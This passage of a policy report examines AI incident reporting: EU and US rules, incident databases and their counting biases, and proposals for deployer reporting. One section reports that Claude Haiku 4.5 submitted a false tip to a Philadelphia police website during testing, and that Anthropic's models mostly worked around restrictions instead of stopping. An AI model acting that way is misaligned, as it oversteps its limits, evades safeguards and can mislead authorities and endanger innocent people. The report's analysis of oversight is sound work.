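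Many existing systems will stay outside the rules for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to most systems sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. A police department could use an existing facial recognition system for more than two years after December 2027 before the rules applied, and a private employer could use an unmodified hiring tool indefinitely without having to comply.

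Some European reports will also go to a regulator outside the country where the harm occurred. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, a company that builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model reports incidents to the AI Office, which forwards the information to the country where the company or its representative is based. If the company is in Ireland and the rejected applicant is in Spain, the AI Office must inform the Irish regulator, but the law has no provision for informing the Spanish one.

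### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

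The false tip submitted by Anthropic's Claude ended up marked as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police could see the tip but not the test that produced it, and without Anthropic's records, a false tip from a model looks much like one from a prankster. Marking this tip as spam protected the investigation, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police would then have needed Anthropic to tell them quickly that the tip was false.

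SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to tell them, because nobody was hurt and the false statement went to the police rather than the developer. Extending the law to cover such incidents would not have ensured prompt reporting, because its 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company that took two months to notice a false tip could report it two weeks later and still be on time. New York's 72-hour deadline would also start only once the company knew enough to suspect an incident.

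The report would also go to a state office, which is allowed but not required to pass it on. A more useful rule for Philadelphia would require developers to monitor what their models do on real websites and promptly tell the owner of any site that a model misuses. Developers would have to review a great deal of activity, but they already hold the records, which the website's owner lacks.

### How the databases collect incidents

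Because there is no general duty to report AI incidents, researchers rely on databases compiled from the news. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and its editors decide whether to accept it. The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and each entry collects the published reports about one event. The OECD's monitor gathers news articles and groups those about the same event. It also includes hazards, which are events that could have led to harm but did not.

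This makes their sizes hard to compare:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How an event gets in | Someone submits a report and an editor accepts it | The monitor groups news articles about the event |
| What it includes | Alleged harms and near misses | Incidents and hazards |
| Available count | 962 incidents in March 2025 | 6,129 incidents in September 2026, after researchers removed hazards and events already in two other databases |

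The first count comes from Richards and colleagues. Allmendinger and colleagues produced the second, and also found a combined 2,872 incidents in the AI Incident Database and a third collection, AIAAIC. Together these make 9,001 incidents since 2016.

The choice of database can strongly affect what a researcher finds. Of the 1,331 child-related incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 (less than 4%) from the AI Incident Database.

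Even a complete list of entries would not show how many harms occurred, because one entry can cover a single victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The 2025 entries include broad reports, such as a statement by OpenAI about its users, as well as individual deaths. Entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because of how a few sources described the problem.

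### Looking up known cases

Several of the incidents in schools, police departments and workplaces have known entries in these databases:

| Case | Database | Date of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition arrests in Detroit | AI Incident Database | By 10 March 2025 |
| AI-generated nude images in Westfield | AI Incident Database | By 10 March 2025 |
| False gun alert at Parkville High School | AI Incident Database | On or after 7 November 2025 |
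| Clarinet mistaken for a gun in Oviedo | OECD monitor | December 2025 |
| False gun alert at Kenwood High School | AIAAIC | By October 2026 |

The first two dates are when Richards and colleagues downloaded the database, so the entries may be much older. The Parkville date is when the false alert happened. An entry's date is also an unreliable guide to when the harm happened. Allmendinger and colleagues could find when the harm began for only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents they compared with company filings. For the other 865, they used the date listed in the database.

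Finding known cases in a database is weak evidence that it records most cases, because both the database and the person checking it learned of them from the news. Suppose 1,000 people are harmed, 50 of the cases reach the news, and a database records 45 of those. Someone who looks up 20 cases from the news would find about 18 and might conclude that the database covers 90% of harms, when it covers only 4.5%.

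The number of articles attached to an entry is not a good measure of public attention. In the data Richards and colleagues downloaded, entries had between one and 58 articles, and a single prolific submitter had often added many of the articles on an incident. One submitter described stopping the search when new articles no longer contained anything interesting or when time ran out. A local incident with three different accounts could therefore have more articles in the database than a national story that hundreds of newspapers copied from one news agency.

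### What a short account leaves out

News reports can be wrong about the cause of an incident, and researchers who classify hundreds of cases may repeat the mistake. At Kenwood, district and police staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it within two minutes, but the principal then reported it to a police officer. Jiao and colleagues, who use Kenwood as an example, list the lack of a "human confirmation step before an armed response" as a contributing failure. A district relying on that classification might add a human check it already had, when it needed a better way to tell people that an alert had been cancelled.

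The study's broader recommendation, that schools consider in advance how people will respond to a system's output, fits Kenwood better. The researchers assigned one main failure to each of the 1,331 incidents. They attributed 779 (59%) to how people and organisations used or governed the system, and 196 (15%) to technical failures in the software.

These shares are provisional. Two researchers classified the incidents independently, and in a check of 150 incidents, their agreement on the type of failure scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is the lowest score usually considered good enough for tentative conclusions. The Kenwood example also suggests that two people can agree on a classification and both be wrong, because they read the same account.

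Sexualisation was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents. The researchers caution that this count reflects which harms become public. A nude image can cause an immediate scandal, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event that a newspaper can report.

### Who responds once an incident is public

In 2023 the AI Incident Database began marking reports as responses when the developer or deployer publicly acknowledged an incident. The editors hoped companies would explain what had gone wrong, as airlines and manufacturers do after an air accident. Richards and colleagues read all 163 reports marked as responses and found that only five met the database's definition. No company appeared to have submitted a response directly.

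Some of the others only quoted a company's reply to a journalist. Even the five official responses contained little technical detail. One was a blog post by Microsoft after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter. Another was a "field incident report" about a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, which shows that a local accident can lead to an official explanation. The companies said they would learn from the incidents but didn't describe any lessons.

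The researchers also saw tentative signs that companies respond more seriously when they harm another organisation. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation, whereas it responded to Tay with a blog post. This comparison rests on very few cases, and the incidents differed in other ways. The editors' marking is also too incomplete to show how many companies responded elsewhere.

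Company filings provide a separate test because they do not depend on a database editor noticing a response. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted incidents and passages from filings to the US securities regulator into 24 types of risk. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not warn investors about the relevant type of risk either before or after the incident.

Companies that supplied the AI system had previously disclosed the relevant risk to investors in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only used one. Amazon, whose delivery drivers complained about its cameras, had such a warning in force for only 8 of 150 incidents. The researchers suggest that a single harm may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company.

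The results favor companies because a filing could count as covering an incident by mentioning the same general kind of risk, without describing the product or the person harmed. Two AI models did most of the classification, and the researchers checked samples by hand. On 100 incidents, the larger model's agreement with a human scored 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents with no relevant warning before or afterwards fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

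Proposals for companies to report AI incidents in their securities filings would still leave out most incidents. Of the 9,001 incidents in the databases, 6,771 involved no company registered with the securities regulator. Public school districts and police departments have no shareholders to warn, so the proposals would not help the pupils at Kenwood or Robert Dillon.

### Should deployers have to report?

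A duty on deployers would put reporting closer to the harm. The EU's Article 26 is one model, but it depends on the deployer recognising a serious incident. A simpler rule would require a report after an event that the deployer cannot easily overlook:

| Setting | Event that requires a report |
|---|---|
| School | An AI alert brings police or a lockdown, and nobody finds a weapon |
| Police department | Prosecutors drop charges against someone whom police first identified by facial recognition |
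| Employer | An injury or dismissal follows an AI system's instruction or score, and the worker disputes it |

The last charges against Kimberlee Williams, the Oklahoma woman wrongly charged in Maryland, were dropped in December 2021. A 15-day reporting deadline would have given the state a report by mid-January 2022, more than four years before the ACLU made her case public in April 2026. A dropped charge does not prove that the match was wrong, since witnesses can also withdraw, but it would give an investigator a reason to check it.

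The time reporting takes is a serious objection if the rule covers every mistake. Suppose a school district receives 4,000 false gun alerts. At half an hour per report, reporting them all would take 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time job for a year. If only 40 of those alerts led to a police response or a lockdown, reporting just those would take 20 hours. The rule would have to include alerts that staff had already cancelled, or it would miss the Kenwood incident.

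The same limit would prevent many trivial reports. The other 3,960 alerts are still needed to calculate an error rate, but the district could report them as a yearly total, which its software should be able to produce automatically. Exempting small deployers, as workplace injury rules exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees, would reduce costs further, but it would also exempt many small-town police departments. The state could instead let vendors prepare small deployers' reports, since a company such as Omnilert already reviews the alerts.

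Incident reports from schools need more care with privacy, because naming a pupil or describing an incident at a small school in detail could expose the person the report was meant to protect. But a regulator doesn't need a name to know which product raised an alert, what staff did and whether police searched anyone. It could receive the full report and publish statewide totals for each vendor. Those totals would be more useful to a school choosing a detector than SB 53's anonymised summaries, because they would show which vendors' products were involved in the most incidents.

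There is some evidence that publishing such information prevents harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that fewer workers were hurt in US mines after the law required mining companies to tell investors about their safety records. Unlike these companies, school boards don't answer to shareholders, but they do answer to parents and voters.

The hardest problem is deployers who don't report. A police department that files nothing looks safer than one that is honest, just as an employer in New York City can avoid an embarrassing audit by publishing none. One remedy is to require separate reports from the vendor and the deployer and compare them. If one list has *a* incidents, the other has *b*, and *m* appear on both, a common estimate of the true total is

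*N* ≈ (*a* × *b*) ÷ *m*

For example, if a vendor reports 30 incidents, schools report 20, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40. The lists contain 35 different incidents, so about five are missing from both. The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. If vendors and schools tend to leave out the same embarrassing cases, the true total will be higher than the estimate. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor in this way would have the same weakness, because both depend on the news.

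Job rejections need a different reporting rule, because employers reject most applicants and no single rejection shows that the software made a mistake. Yearly figures on how many people each tool rejected, by job and by group, would reveal more than thousands of individual reports. Employers would have to submit these figures whether or not anyone complained.
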